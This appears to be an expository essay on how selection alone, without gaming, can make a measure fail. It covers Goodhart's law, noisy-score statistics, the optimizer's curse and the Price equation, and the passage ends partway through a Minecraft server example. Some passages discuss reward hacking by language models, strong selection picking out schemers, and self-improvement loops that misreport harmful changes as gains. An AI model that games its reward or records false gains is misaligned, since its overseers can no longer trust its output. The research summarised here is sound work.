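# How Selection Alone Can Make a Measure Fail: Goodhart Effects Without Gaming

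## What it means for a measure to fail through selection

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it to make decisions. The usual explanation is gaming, in which people find out what counts and raise the number without doing the work it stood for. But a measure can also fail when nobody games it, because those who score well stay and grow, and others imitate them.

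Suppose every research lab in a field is honest, but some run large, slow studies and others run small, quick ones, whose positive results are more often false. Journals prefer positive results, so the quick labs publish more. Universities hire on publications, so the quick labs place more of their students, who go on to run labs in the way they learned. After a few academic generations, the field has more papers and a larger share of them is wrong, though no one has cheated and no lab has had to change its methods. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulate this process with scientists who never cheat. They compare it to the evolution of the giraffe, whose neck grew longer because long-necked animals got more food and left more offspring, not because individual giraffes stretched their necks.

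The target is what people want, which in the example is true findings. The proxy is the measurable score that stands in for the target, here the number of publications. Selection is change in a population that happens because some members stay, grow or leave copies more than others do. Gaming is a change in behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the target. The labs in the example undergo selection without gaming, so the failure is agentless, meaning it doesn't require anyone to aim at the proxy. The hiring committee does look at publication counts, but no one in the labs tries to raise them.

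Real fields contain both. Smaldino and McElreath point out that a cheater may invent a trick that then spreads through its consequences, and that such tricks can come to dominate a field even if very few people ever invent one. A student who learns the trick from a successful supervisor may think of it as ordinary good practice. So asking whether there was gaming is often less useful than asking how much of a change came from turnover in the population and how much came from within-unit change, meaning that the labs, firms or people themselves began to act differently.

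### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The first of the two laws came out of British monetary policy. The UK authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it troublesome. In a recollection that the blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces, he writes that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 might have weakened the old statistical relationships anyway. What struck him was that the breakdowns seemed worst for the very quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he therefore remarked that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke. The version most people know today is shorter: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".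 (In that slogan the "target" is the number itself, not the thing that people want.)

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in 1976, which Smaldino and McElreath quote at the start of their paper. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt the indicator, and the more its use will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Most of his examples were of people reacting to pressure, such as police departments that left complaints unrecorded to raise the share of crimes they solved.

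Both laws began as claims about control and corruption, so they are naturally read as claims about gaming. Campbell had also written about selection, in a 1965 essay on "variation and selective retention" in culture. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, count four theses in the essay, one of which is that natural selection operates directly on cultural habits. They give the example of drunk driving. If the habit is mainly cultural, the deaths it causes remove drunk drivers from the people others might imitate, just as surely as they remove the drivers' genes. In a later address, Campbell summarized the idea as "blind variation and systematic selective retention" and applied it to both biological and social evolution.

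Campbell's law and his 1965 essay both apply when habits are retained according to how they score on an indicator. Habits vary for all sorts of reasons, and the ones that happen to score well persist. Smaldino and McElreath, who cite both works, make this connection for science. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, likewise trace proxy failure to "incentivization or selection".

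### Cumulative selection and one-round filters

Selection that builds on itself requires three conditions, which Smaldino and McElreath take from Darwin: the members of a population must vary, the variation must affect survival or reproduction, and it must be heritable, so that new members resemble the ones they come from. Labs meet all three without any genes. Research practices differ, the habits that lead to publications also lead to jobs, and apprentices pick up their habits from mentors, peers, and well-known researchers they have never met.

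The biologist Richard Lewontin drew up the best-known modern version of this list of conditions in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reviews the objections to it. One, from the philosopher Samir Okasha, concerns the last condition and also applies to labs. Even if quick labs train more students, and students tend to work like their teachers, the field may not shift toward quicker methods. This happens if the quick labs with the most students are the ones whose students don't adopt their methods, while the students who follow their teachers come from quick labs that train only a few. For the field to shift, the more students a lab trains, the quicker those students' methods must be on average. Whether that is true of a given field has to be checked with data.

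Selection without inheritance is a filter, a single round of selection such as an exam with a pass mark. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, call this subset selection. When a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer, the average speed of the herd goes up, although no reindeer runs faster than before. An industry's average performance rises in the same way when its weakest firms go bankrupt. Each round reduces variety, until there is nothing left to choose between. Their other type, generative selection, includes imperfect copying, which keeps producing new variants, so the process can continue indefinitely. Neither type implies improvement. They note that it would still be selection if the wolverine killed the fastest reindeer or a dictator eliminated the most efficient firms.

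Repeating a filter does not turn it into evolution. In a passage from *The Blind Watchmaker* quoted by Spiral Nature, Richard Dawkins describes cumulative selection as feeding the results of one sieving into the next. Taken literally, this description would include a stack of ever finer sieves. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) follows the philosopher Karen Neander in excluding such a stack, because the beads that reach the bottom are just those that would have passed the finest mesh alone. By the same reasoning, a company that promotes people six times on one fixed score is applying something close to a single strict filter, unless newcomers learn from those who were promoted.

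Cumulative selection can find a target far faster than random search. Arthur calculates the difference using Dawkins's imaginary combination lock, which has 23 wheels of letters. Someone who spins every wheel at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase. Someone who leaves each wheel alone once it shows the right letter would need about ten minutes. This works only if the gains last. If correct letters slip back too often, the search becomes as good as random, and by analogy a method of research has to pass from teacher to student fairly intact. A filter can only pick out ways of scoring well on a proxy that are already in the pool, but cumulative selection can assemble an elaborate new one that no one designed.

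### Three meanings of "degradation"

People who say that selection has degraded a measure may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In the mildest failure, the selected options turn out worse than their scores suggested. An imperfect score reflects both merit and luck, and the top scorers have usually had more than their share of luck. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Taller players do tend to be better, but a coach who expects this trend to hold as strongly among the chosen players will be disappointed. A statistician can largely prevent the disappointment by adjusting extreme scores toward the average in advance. Scott Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* explains that when this is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best bet.

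The proxy may also stop ranking well among the cases it selects. Among players who are all close to seven feet tall, height is a poor guide to who is better, even if it is a fair guide in the general population. Sometimes the ranking even reverses. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the damage is slight. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge merit, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the measure's top values.

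The most serious meaning is that the target declines, as when the average player gets worse or a smaller share of published findings is true. This does not follow from the other two meanings. A firm that hires on a noisy test will find that its recruits fall short of their scores and that the scores barely predict which recruits are better, but its staff may still be far better than if it had hired at random. Selection lowers the target only if the members that become more common have less of it, on average, than those that become less common. The quick labs fit that description because the shortcut that raises their output also makes their findings less reliable.

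Authors differ over which kind of failure they mean. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, which is a loss of ranking power. Smaldino and McElreath worry about a rising rate of false discoveries, which is a decline of the target.

### Four variants, and which of them need an agent

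Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by mechanism into four variants. The basketball examples come from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, where Garrabrant first proposed the scheme.

| Variant | What goes wrong | What it requires | Basketball example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing a favourable error | Selection only | The best player is 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good |
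| Extremal | Very high scores lie in a region where the old relationship no longer holds | Selection only | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Somebody raises the score by a route that does not raise the goal | An intervention by whoever is in charge | A person takes up basketball in order to grow taller |
| Adversarial | Others with goals of their own exploit the score | Other agents | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

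The extremal variant has two sources. A relationship estimated from ordinary cases may have been too simple all along, like a straight line through data that curve further out. Or the world may work differently at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they can tolerate. Their example of the causal variant is a planner who uses wind measurements to site windmills and builds so many that the windmills change the wind. *Goodhart Taxonomy* offers a simple test for the causal variant, which disappears if one picks among existing cases with high scores without changing the scores.

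That test defines the subject fairly well. Failure through selection alone is regressional or extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant mostly discuss a cut-off on a score, but they note that evolution is also a form of selection pressure, in which each set of candidates descends from those selected before. The lab example seems to involve both types of failure. One round of hiring on publications causes mainly regressional failure, because some of the people hired were just lucky. Many rounds with inheritance can cause extremal failure, by leading a field to methods that were rare or unknown at the start and for which publishing a lot and being right no longer go together.

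*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The history supports this objection. Goodhart was talking about control, *Goodhart Taxonomy* itself names the adversarial variant as the main mechanism behind his law, and Demski and Garrabrant agree that people usually have the adversarial variant in mind. But the dispute is about a label, and even if the regressional variant is excluded, the extremal variant can still occur without an agent.

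The adversarial variant is less distinct from the others than it looks in the table. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough search space is bound to contain some possibilities that carry out adversarial strategies. Someone who selects hard on a score may therefore pick a schemer without intending to reward scheming.

### Gradient descent, policies and reward hacking

Machine learning routinely uses searches of that kind. A neural network computes its output from a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Gradient descent trains the network by working out which small change to each parameter would most improve its score, making all those changes at once, and repeating the step many thousands of times. In a language model, the parameters determine a policy, which is the probability of each possible response to a prompt. Training on a reward makes high-scoring responses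 more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The reward is a proxy, often the output of a second network, a reward model, trained to predict human judgments. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model scores well on the reward without doing the intended task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple case. If informative answers also tend to be long, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to longer answers, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper reserves the word "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, which is not necessary for this kind of padding. The process resembles what happened to the labs, except that training adjusts a single model, with no rivals that die out or leave students behind.

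## Statistical theory: what one round of selection on a noisy score does

Let V be a candidate's target value, which the selector wants but cannot see, and let X be an error. The selector sees only the score:

S = V + X

The error includes everything that affects the score but not the target, such as luck on the day or a lenient examiner. Suppose for now that V and X are independent, so that good candidates are neither luckier nor unluckier than bad ones, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Nobody games the score, and the selector keeps everyone who scores above a cut-off.

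### Normal errors

V and X have the same distribution, and we cannot tell from the score how much each contributed, so a candidate who scores S has an expected target value of S/2. On average, half of any selected group's high score is therefore error.

| Group kept | Mean score | Mean target | Correlation of score and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
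| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| Top one in a million | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.19 |

Each time the selector tightens the cut-off, the mean target among those selected rises, but the score becomes a worse guide to which of them has the higher target. If two people are picked at random from the whole pool, the higher scorer has the higher target 75% of the time, compared with about 59% for two people picked from the top 1% of scorers.

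Statisticians call this weakening range restriction. Selection narrows the spread of scores a great deal, from a standard deviation of 1.41 in the pool to 0.44 in the top 1%. But people with the same score still differ in their targets as much as before. Let ρ be the correlation in the pool, and let k be the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation in the pool. The correlation in the selected group is then

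ρ′ = ρk / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²k²)

For a normal score and a cut-off z standard deviations above the mean, k² = 1 − λ(λ − z), where λ is the height of the standard normal curve at z divided by the share of candidates who pass. For the top 1%, z is 2.33 and λ is 2.67, so k is about 0.31 and ρ′ about 0.30. The formula for ρ′ assumes that the expected target rises in a straight line with the score and that the scatter around that line is the same at every score. Personnel psychologists use it in reverse to estimate how well a hiring test would have predicted performance among all applicants when they have performance data only for those hired.

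An extra point of score still adds half a point to the expected target, in the top 1% as in the whole pool. The correlation is lower in the top 1% because the scores there vary less. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign" because the target grows without limit even as the correlation tends to zero. They also drop the assumption that the target and the error are independent. If a is the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the mean target of the selected group grows like (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the cut-off. This factor is one half in the example above. It is negative when c is less than −a, which is possible only if the error varies more than the target. The score then correlates negatively with the target in the whole pool too, so a sensible selector would not have used it.

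*Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves that scaling up the error never improves the selected group if the share of candidates kept stays the same. With a fixed pass mark, that share can change, and more error can raise the mean target of those who pass. Suppose the target is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the pass mark is −2. An exam without error fails 2.3% of candidates, and those who pass have a mean target of 0.06. Adding independent normal error with variance 1 raises the failure rate to 7.9%, and those who fail now include some whose target is above the pass mark. The mean target of those who pass still rises to 0.11, because the exam fails more candidates.

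### Heavy-tailed errors

With normal errors, a score of 6 most likely comes from a target near 3 and an error near 3, because two values near 3 are much more likely than a single value near 6. With heavy-tailed errors, a single extreme value is the more likely explanation. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that when the sum of two heavy-tailed variables is large, it is usually because one of them is extreme.

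A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails. If the error follows this distribution, scaled so that its variance is still 1, the correlation in the pool is still 0.71. The top 10% have a mean target of 1.28, slightly better than with normal errors. The mean peaks at about 1.40 when the selector keeps the top 3%, then drops to 1.22 for the top 1%, 0.53 for the top 0.1% and 0.05 for the top one in a million. The best candidates still score well, but at the most extreme scores they are outnumbered by ordinary candidates with very large positive errors. Checking the score on the top 10% would not reveal this decline.

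Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is independent and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the mean target of the selected group returns to the pool average as the cut-off rises. They also prove that if the error instead has a light enough tail, as normal errors do, and the target has no upper limit, the mean target grows without limit.

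In an intermediate case, further selection eventually neither helps nor harms. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 with exponentially distributed errors. Beyond a certain cut-off, the correlation is exactly zero and the mean target stays constant.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, explain what separates these cases. Suppose candidates are either skilled (V = 1) or unskilled (V = 0). To reach a cut-off c, an unskilled candidate needs luck (a positive error) of at least c, but a skilled one needs only c − 1. Raising the cut-off slightly removes the members of each group who had just enough luck. The share removed depends on the error's hazard function, which is the density at a given value divided by the probability of exceeding that value. If the hazard function rises, as it does for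 normal errors, the unskilled drop out faster and selection keeps improving the group. If it is constant, as it is for exponential errors, both groups shrink at the same rate. If it eventually falls, as it does for log-normal and power-law errors, the skilled eventually drop out faster and their share of those selected falls.

Denrell and colleagues also simulate an industry of 50 firms. Each period the worst-performing tenth exits, and new firms, half of them skilled, take their place. A firm's luck is fixed when it enters. If luck is normally distributed, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If it comes from a t distribution with one degree of freedom, the share rises at first and then falls back to nearly 50%, and firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20. The survivors have in effect passed one very strict cut. The problem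 disappears when the simulation redraws each firm's luck every period, because each survival is then a new test, and the early tests, which do not require extreme luck, remain informative. (A fund's track record is a mixture of the two, since some kinds of luck last longer than a year.)

These results mostly concern the limit, and real selectors stop well short of it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore simulates best-of-N selection for N up to 512, where the selector draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. With normal errors, the target kept rising as N grew. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levelled off. With t-distributed errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, it rose and then fell at all six levels of correlation between score and target. A higher correlation delayed and softened the fall but did not prevent it.

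*On Goodhart's law* also offers a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 in the pool, it advises keeping at least about the top 49%. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too cautious as a general guide because it comes from cases with a bounded target and thick-tailed errors. There is no such limit when errors are normal. In one of the paper's examples, where the target also follows a power law, the trouble starts only when the selector keeps about one candidate in four million.

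The same paper explains why the correlation can turn negative. With a power-law error, the more luck a candidate needs to reach the cut-off, the further the candidate is likely to overshoot it. Bad candidates need the most luck, so the ones who pass tend to score higher than the good candidates. The paper calls a negative correlation a "strong" Goodhart effect and a correlation near zero a "weak" one. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead call the effect weak if the target stays below its maximum, and strong only if selection drives the target to its minimum.

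With independent errors, however, the selected group is never worse on average than a random draw from the pool, because a candidate with a higher target value has at least as good a chance of passing, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Stricter selection may still produce a worse group than milder selection.

### Errors that are larger for some candidates

A small school's average test result varies more from year to year than a large school's, so small schools are overrepresented at both ends of a league table even if they teach no better or worse. Selecting the top schools therefore partly selects for small size.

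Unequal error variances can spoil a ranking even when every error is normally distributed. Suppose half of a pool is steady and half is erratic. The target has variance 1 in both halves, but the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for steady candidates and 3 for erratic ones. Most candidates who score 4 are erratic, and their mean target is about 0.43. A much larger share of those who score 2 are steady, and the mean there is about 0.78. A selector who prefers a candidate who scored 4 to one who scored 2 is therefore usually making a mistake. The mean target does not return to 0.78 until scores are near 8.

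*A normative theory of luck* (2023) summarizes a 2012 model of top performers by Denrell and Liu that builds on this idea. In the model, some people are in situations that magnify early luck, such as a market driven by word of mouth, and people's situations vary more than their merit. The very top performers are mostly those whose luck was magnified the most, and the "second best" have more merit on average. The article supports this with data on 8,297 acts in the US Billboard charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at only about 40 to 45, while those that reached places 22 to 30 had the best prospects. This fits the model, but charts record popularity, so the data cannot show that the runners-up were more talented.

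So far the size of the error has not depended on the target. If it does, the guarantees for light tails no longer hold. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1, people with V between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and everyone else has no error at all. Above a cut-off of 6 there are about 1.3 candidates in a thousand from the middle band, and only about one in a billion whose target really exceeds 6. However high the cut-off, the mean target of the selected group stops growing. (The paper gives its limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the people at the top of the middle band need the least luck, but the conclusion is the same.)

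Unlike independent errors, dependent errors can also make selection worse than choosing at random. In some of the simulations in *Whether or Where?* with unequal error sizes, best-of-N selection did worse than a random pick, even though the score's overall ranking accuracy was as high as 0.828 in one of these cases. *On Goodhart's law* constructs an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but has its thickest tail where the target is lowest. The mean target of the selected group then falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a related case and find that the target falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail thickness alone does not predict the damage.

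Systematic errors in a score can do the same kind of harm even without random error. In a toy simulation of a recommender system, *On Goodhart's law* drew 100,000 random settings for the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how easily users get hooked. The correlation between the measure and the goal was 0.8. The best setting reached 56,539 on the goal, while the setting with the highest measured score reached 986.

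### The optimizer's curse and its remedy

Choosing the option with the highest estimate also leads to disappointment, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named the optimizer's curse. They imagine three options, each truly worth 0, with unbiased estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. Selection alone makes the highest of the three estimates average 0.85, so a person who takes it at face value should expect to be disappointed by that much.

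The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. When they are 1 apart, the disappointment is 0.54 and the selector picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, it is 0.07 and the selector picks the best one 98% of the time. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original article reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

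The remedy is the adjustment toward the average mentioned earlier, which statisticians call shrinkage. When target and error are normal and independent, the best estimate of the target is

mean + r × (score − mean), where r = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

In the example at the start of this section, r is one half, so the forecast for the top 1%, whose mean score is 3.77, is 1.88, which is correct. Smith and Winkler call this kind of Bayesian adjustment "disciplined skepticism".

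If all the scores are equally noisy, they shrink by the same proportion and the candidates stay in the same order. If some scores are noisier than others, shrinking can improve the choice of candidate as well as the forecast. For example, a candidate with a reliable score of 2 gets an estimate of 1.6, while one with a much noisier score of 4 gets only 0.4. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which the target has variance 1 and each score is 10 points too high or too low, with equal odds. Ranking by raw score puts nearly all the candidates with inflated scores first. But a score of 11 almost certainly means a target of 1, and so does a score of −9, so a Bayesian estimate removes nearly all of the noise.

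To shrink scores correctly, the selector has to know the mean of the pool and the variances of target and error. From the scores alone, the selector can learn only the sum of the two variances, so a score variance of 2 could be all merit, all luck or any mixture. The selector can measure the same candidates twice and treat whatever changes as error, but luck that lasts, like that of Denrell's firms at entry, looks just like skill on a second measurement. The selector can also observe the target itself in a sample of candidates, later or at greater expense.

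Even a selector who knows both variances can forecast badly without knowing the tails of the distributions. In the earlier example of t-distributed error with variance 1, a selector who knows the variances are equal halves every score, and so forecasts a target value of 5 for someone who scores 10. The correct estimate is about 0.4. To learn this from data, the selector would have to know how common errors of that size are, and a sample of a few hundred candidates will probably contain none. More data from the middle of the distribution would not help much, because the correct estimate depends on how the error is distributed beyond the range of the sample.

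Kwa and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to measure the tails of reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 generated texts looked roughly normal, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so they could not rule out dangerous extremes among the rest. They also point out that light tails alone would not show that optimization is safe. Earlier experiments had found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and quality are not independent.

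A score can also be accurate on average and completely wrong at the one point the selector chooses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which an analyst fits a straight line to data on randomly assigned treatments. The line predicts the best outcome at the largest treatment, so the analyst chooses it, but the true outcome there is zero. The line's average error is still small if the region where it fails is small. Choosing the treatment on one part of the data and evaluating it on another, a common safeguard, does not expose the problem.

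### Is it only a forecasting error?

One objection is that regression to the mean is a mistake in the forecast, not a failure of the measure. Gelman (2026) takes this view in *The optimizer's curse*, arguing that the optimizer does not decide badly but that a naive estimate of the decision's value is too high. For randomized experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimated and true value from the loss from picking the wrong treatment, which depends only on which treatment one picks.

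The objection is correct when errors are normal, independent and of equal variance, since the highest scorer is still the best choice. The falling correlation becomes a practical problem only if an institution keeps using the same score within the selected group, for example to award bonuses among people who were all admitted on it, because differences in score within that group are mostly luck.

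With unequal errors or heavy tails, picking the highest score can be the wrong choice, so the objection no longer works. Converting the scores into proper estimates first is good advice where it is possible, but if a 2 can be better than a 4, the score itself is no longer something to maximize.

A pure forecasting error can also do harm when the decision depends on the size of the forecast, as when a firm replaces something it has with an option that looks better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a language-model system that modifies itself over many rounds. In each round it tests several proposed changes on fresh data and adopts the best-scoring one if that seems to beat the current version. Suppose that each round has ten proposals, that each would actually make the system worse by 0.1, and that the test error has a standard deviation of 0.2. Ignoring any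 error in the current version's own score, the best-scoring proposal will look like an improvement about 39 times in 40. Proper shrinkage would prevent this, because the proposals are all equally bad and the right estimate for each is −0.1, whatever its score. Without shrinkage, the system gets worse by almost 0.1 per round on average, while every change it adopts is recorded as a gain.

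## The Price equation: separating selection from change within units

When the average false-positive rate in a field rises, sloppy labs may have come to make up a larger share of the field, or the labs may all have become sloppier. Usually both happen to some extent. In 1970, the evolutionary geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in an average into these two parts. Price was interested in selection beyond genetics. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes a manuscript from about that time in which Price described a general selection theory as "a theory waiting to be born".

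### Derivation

Suppose that unit i makes up a share qᵢ of a population and has a trait value zᵢ. The unit might be a lab and the trait its false-positive rate, meaning how often it reports an effect that isn't there. The population average is

z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ

Some time later, the successors of unit i make up a share wᵢqᵢ of the population. A lab's successors may be the same lab a year on, or the labs that its students founded. The number wᵢ is the unit's relative success. It is 1 for a unit that keeps its share, 2 for one that doubles it and 0 for one that disappears without successors. Because shares always add up to 1, the average of w is 1. If the successors' average trait value is zᵢ + Δzᵢ, the new population average is

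z̄′ = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)

Subtracting the old average gives

Δz̄ = [Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ] + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The bracket contains the average of w times z, minus the average of z. Since w averages 1, this is the same as E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of a covariance. So

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance term, which is the selection part, equals the change that would have occurred if every successor had been an exact copy of its predecessor. It is positive if units with a high z tend to succeed, negative if they tend to fail, and zero if success is unrelated to z. Borgstede's *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* gives an example without living things. The fastest molecules at the surface of a liquid are the most likely to escape as vapour, so the remaining liquid cools, though no molecule needs to slow down.

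The other term, the within-unit part, is the average difference between successors and their predecessors. It gives more weight to successful units, so a change in a lab that leaves no successors adds nothing to it. Frank emphasizes that this term contains everything other than selection, including learning, copying errors, new regulations and lightning strikes.

*The generalized Price equation* (Frank and Godsoe, 2020) describes the formula as the chain rule applied to an average. The shares change first, with the traits held fixed, and then the traits change at the new shares.

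### Three labs

Three labs start out equal in size.

| Lab | False-positive rate | Relative success | Later share of the field | Successors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1/3 | 0.10 |
| Quick | 0.20 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 0.18 |

The mean rate at the start is 0.117. The products of success and rate are 0.025, 0.100 and 0.300, which average 0.142, so the covariance is 0.142 − 0.117 = 0.025. The within-lab shifts are +0.01, 0 and −0.02. Their products with success are 0.005, 0 and −0.030, which average −0.0083. The mean rate therefore rises by 0.025 − 0.0083 = 0.0167, from 0.117 to 0.133.

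The field is less reliable than before, although a survey of these labs would look encouraging. The quick lab's successors, now half the field, have cut their error rate by two percentage points, and only the smallest group got worse, by one point. Overall reliability fell because the quick lab's successors have taken over part of the careful lab's share and are still three times as error-prone.

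### Proxy and target

To study a Goodhart effect, one writes the equation twice with the same w, once for the proxy S and once for the target V:

ΔS̄ = Cov(w, S) + E(wΔS)

ΔV̄ = Cov(w, V) + E(wΔV)

Failure without gaming appears in the covariance terms, when Cov(w, S) is positive and Cov(w, V) is negative. Suppose the three labs publish two, four and six papers a year, and their success is proportional to their output. Selection alone then raises the average from 4 to 4.67 papers a year and the false-positive rate by 0.025.

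Gaming appears in the within-unit terms. Suppose instead that all three labs keep their shares, but each learns to get an extra paper from its data by reporting whichever comparison works, and this adds 0.025 to its false-positive rate. The field's reliability falls by the same amount as before, but now both covariances are zero. Ending the reward for papers could undo this damage, because the labs could go back to their old methods. In the selection case, the quick lab has no careful methods to go back to.

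However, the two terms don't fully separate selection from gaming. Change within labs also includes honest mistakes and reactions to new equipment or rules, so a rising proxy and a falling target within labs are consistent with gaming but don't prove it. If a lab began to game its publication count before the period under study and has grown since, its growth adds to the covariance, because the equation separates growth from change during one period, regardless of what caused the differences between labs at the start.

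When does selection on a proxy lower the target? Frank shows how to extend the covariance term with a regression. If success depends on both score and target, so that w = βS + γV plus a constant and an unrelated remainder, then

Cov(w, V) = β Cov(S, V) + γ Var(V)

The coefficient γ is positive if, for example, failed replications damage a lab's prospects regardless of how much it publishes. When β is positive and γ is not negative, selection lowers the target only if score and target are negatively related among the existing units, strongly enough to outweigh any direct reward for the target. This can't happen if the score is just the target plus independent luck, because Cov(S, V) then equals Var(V), which is positive. Some units must score higher because of something that lowers the target, as the quick labs do.

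If the trait is success itself, the selection term becomes Var(w), which is never negative. Selection therefore cannot lower the average of a proxy that fully determines success, but the average can still fall if copying errors outweigh the gain from selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes this point about fitness, which is guaranteed to increase in its model only if mutation rates are very low.

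### Selection inside a unit

A lab is itself a population of researchers, so its own change Δzᵢ has a Price equation too:

Δzᵢ = Covᵢ(w, z) + Eᵢ(wΔz)

Here the covariance and the average run over the members of lab i. Substituting this into the original equation splits the within-lab part into selection among researchers and change in the researchers themselves. One can repeat the step for successively smaller units, as far as the data allow.

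Suppose the lab with a rate of 0.10 has two researchers who do equal amounts of work, one with a rate of 0.05 and the other with 0.15. A year later the second does three-quarters of the work, and the lab's rate is 0.125. An analyst who compares labs records the increase of 0.025 as within-unit change, while an analyst who compares researchers records it as selection, since neither researcher's rate has changed.

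Whether a failure counts as agentless therefore depends on the unit. If the head of the lab shifted the work to publish more, the lab gamed its score through selection among its researchers. If the careful researcher cut her hours to look after a child, nobody was trying to raise the score, though the numbers are the same in both cases. Units can also be smaller than a researcher. Borgstede treats reinforcement, in which a person repeats whatever was rewarded before, as selection among that person's own past behaviours. A researcher who drifts toward whatever got published last time, without thinking about it, changes as a unit but may not be gaming in any ordinary sense.

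Selection at different levels can also have opposite effects. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) notes that competition within a group may favour selfish strategies, while competition between groups often favours cooperative ones. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, found opposite effects among Danish firms, whose labour productivity grew by only 0.81% between 1993 and 1997. When Holm treated all firms as a single population, selection among them contributed 0.23 percentage points. When he grouped them by industry, selection among firms within industries added 1.88 points and selection among industries subtracted 1.98. Workers were moving to more productive firms within each industry but also toward less productive industries, two large movements that the single-population figure didn't show.

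*Spatial Selection and the Multiscale Dynamics of Urban Change* (2025) applies the same nesting to neighbourhood incomes. An area's average income can change because some of its parts grow faster than others or because incomes change within each part. The selection term accounted for about half of the variation among communities in how much inequality changed.

### Rules on Minecraft servers

Few researchers have applied the equation to institutions, partly because it needs repeated measurements of many comparable organizations. Such data are available for the video game Minecraft, whose players gather on separately run servers. Each server's administrators set its rules by installing plugins, small programs that enforce the rules automatically. For *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution*, Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022) collected data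 on about 370,000 servers between November 2014 and November 2016. They removed servers that were disconnected, lasted less than a month or did not report their rules in full, which left about 14,000 (the paper gives both 14,859 and 13,859).

They sorted the plugins into four types: administrative rules, which give administrators more control over players, and rules for information, communication and the economy. The trait z was the proportion of a server's rules of a given type. Each server was weighted by its share of all active players, and w was the relative growth of its membership over a month. The average of z therefore measured how widespread a type of rule was among players.

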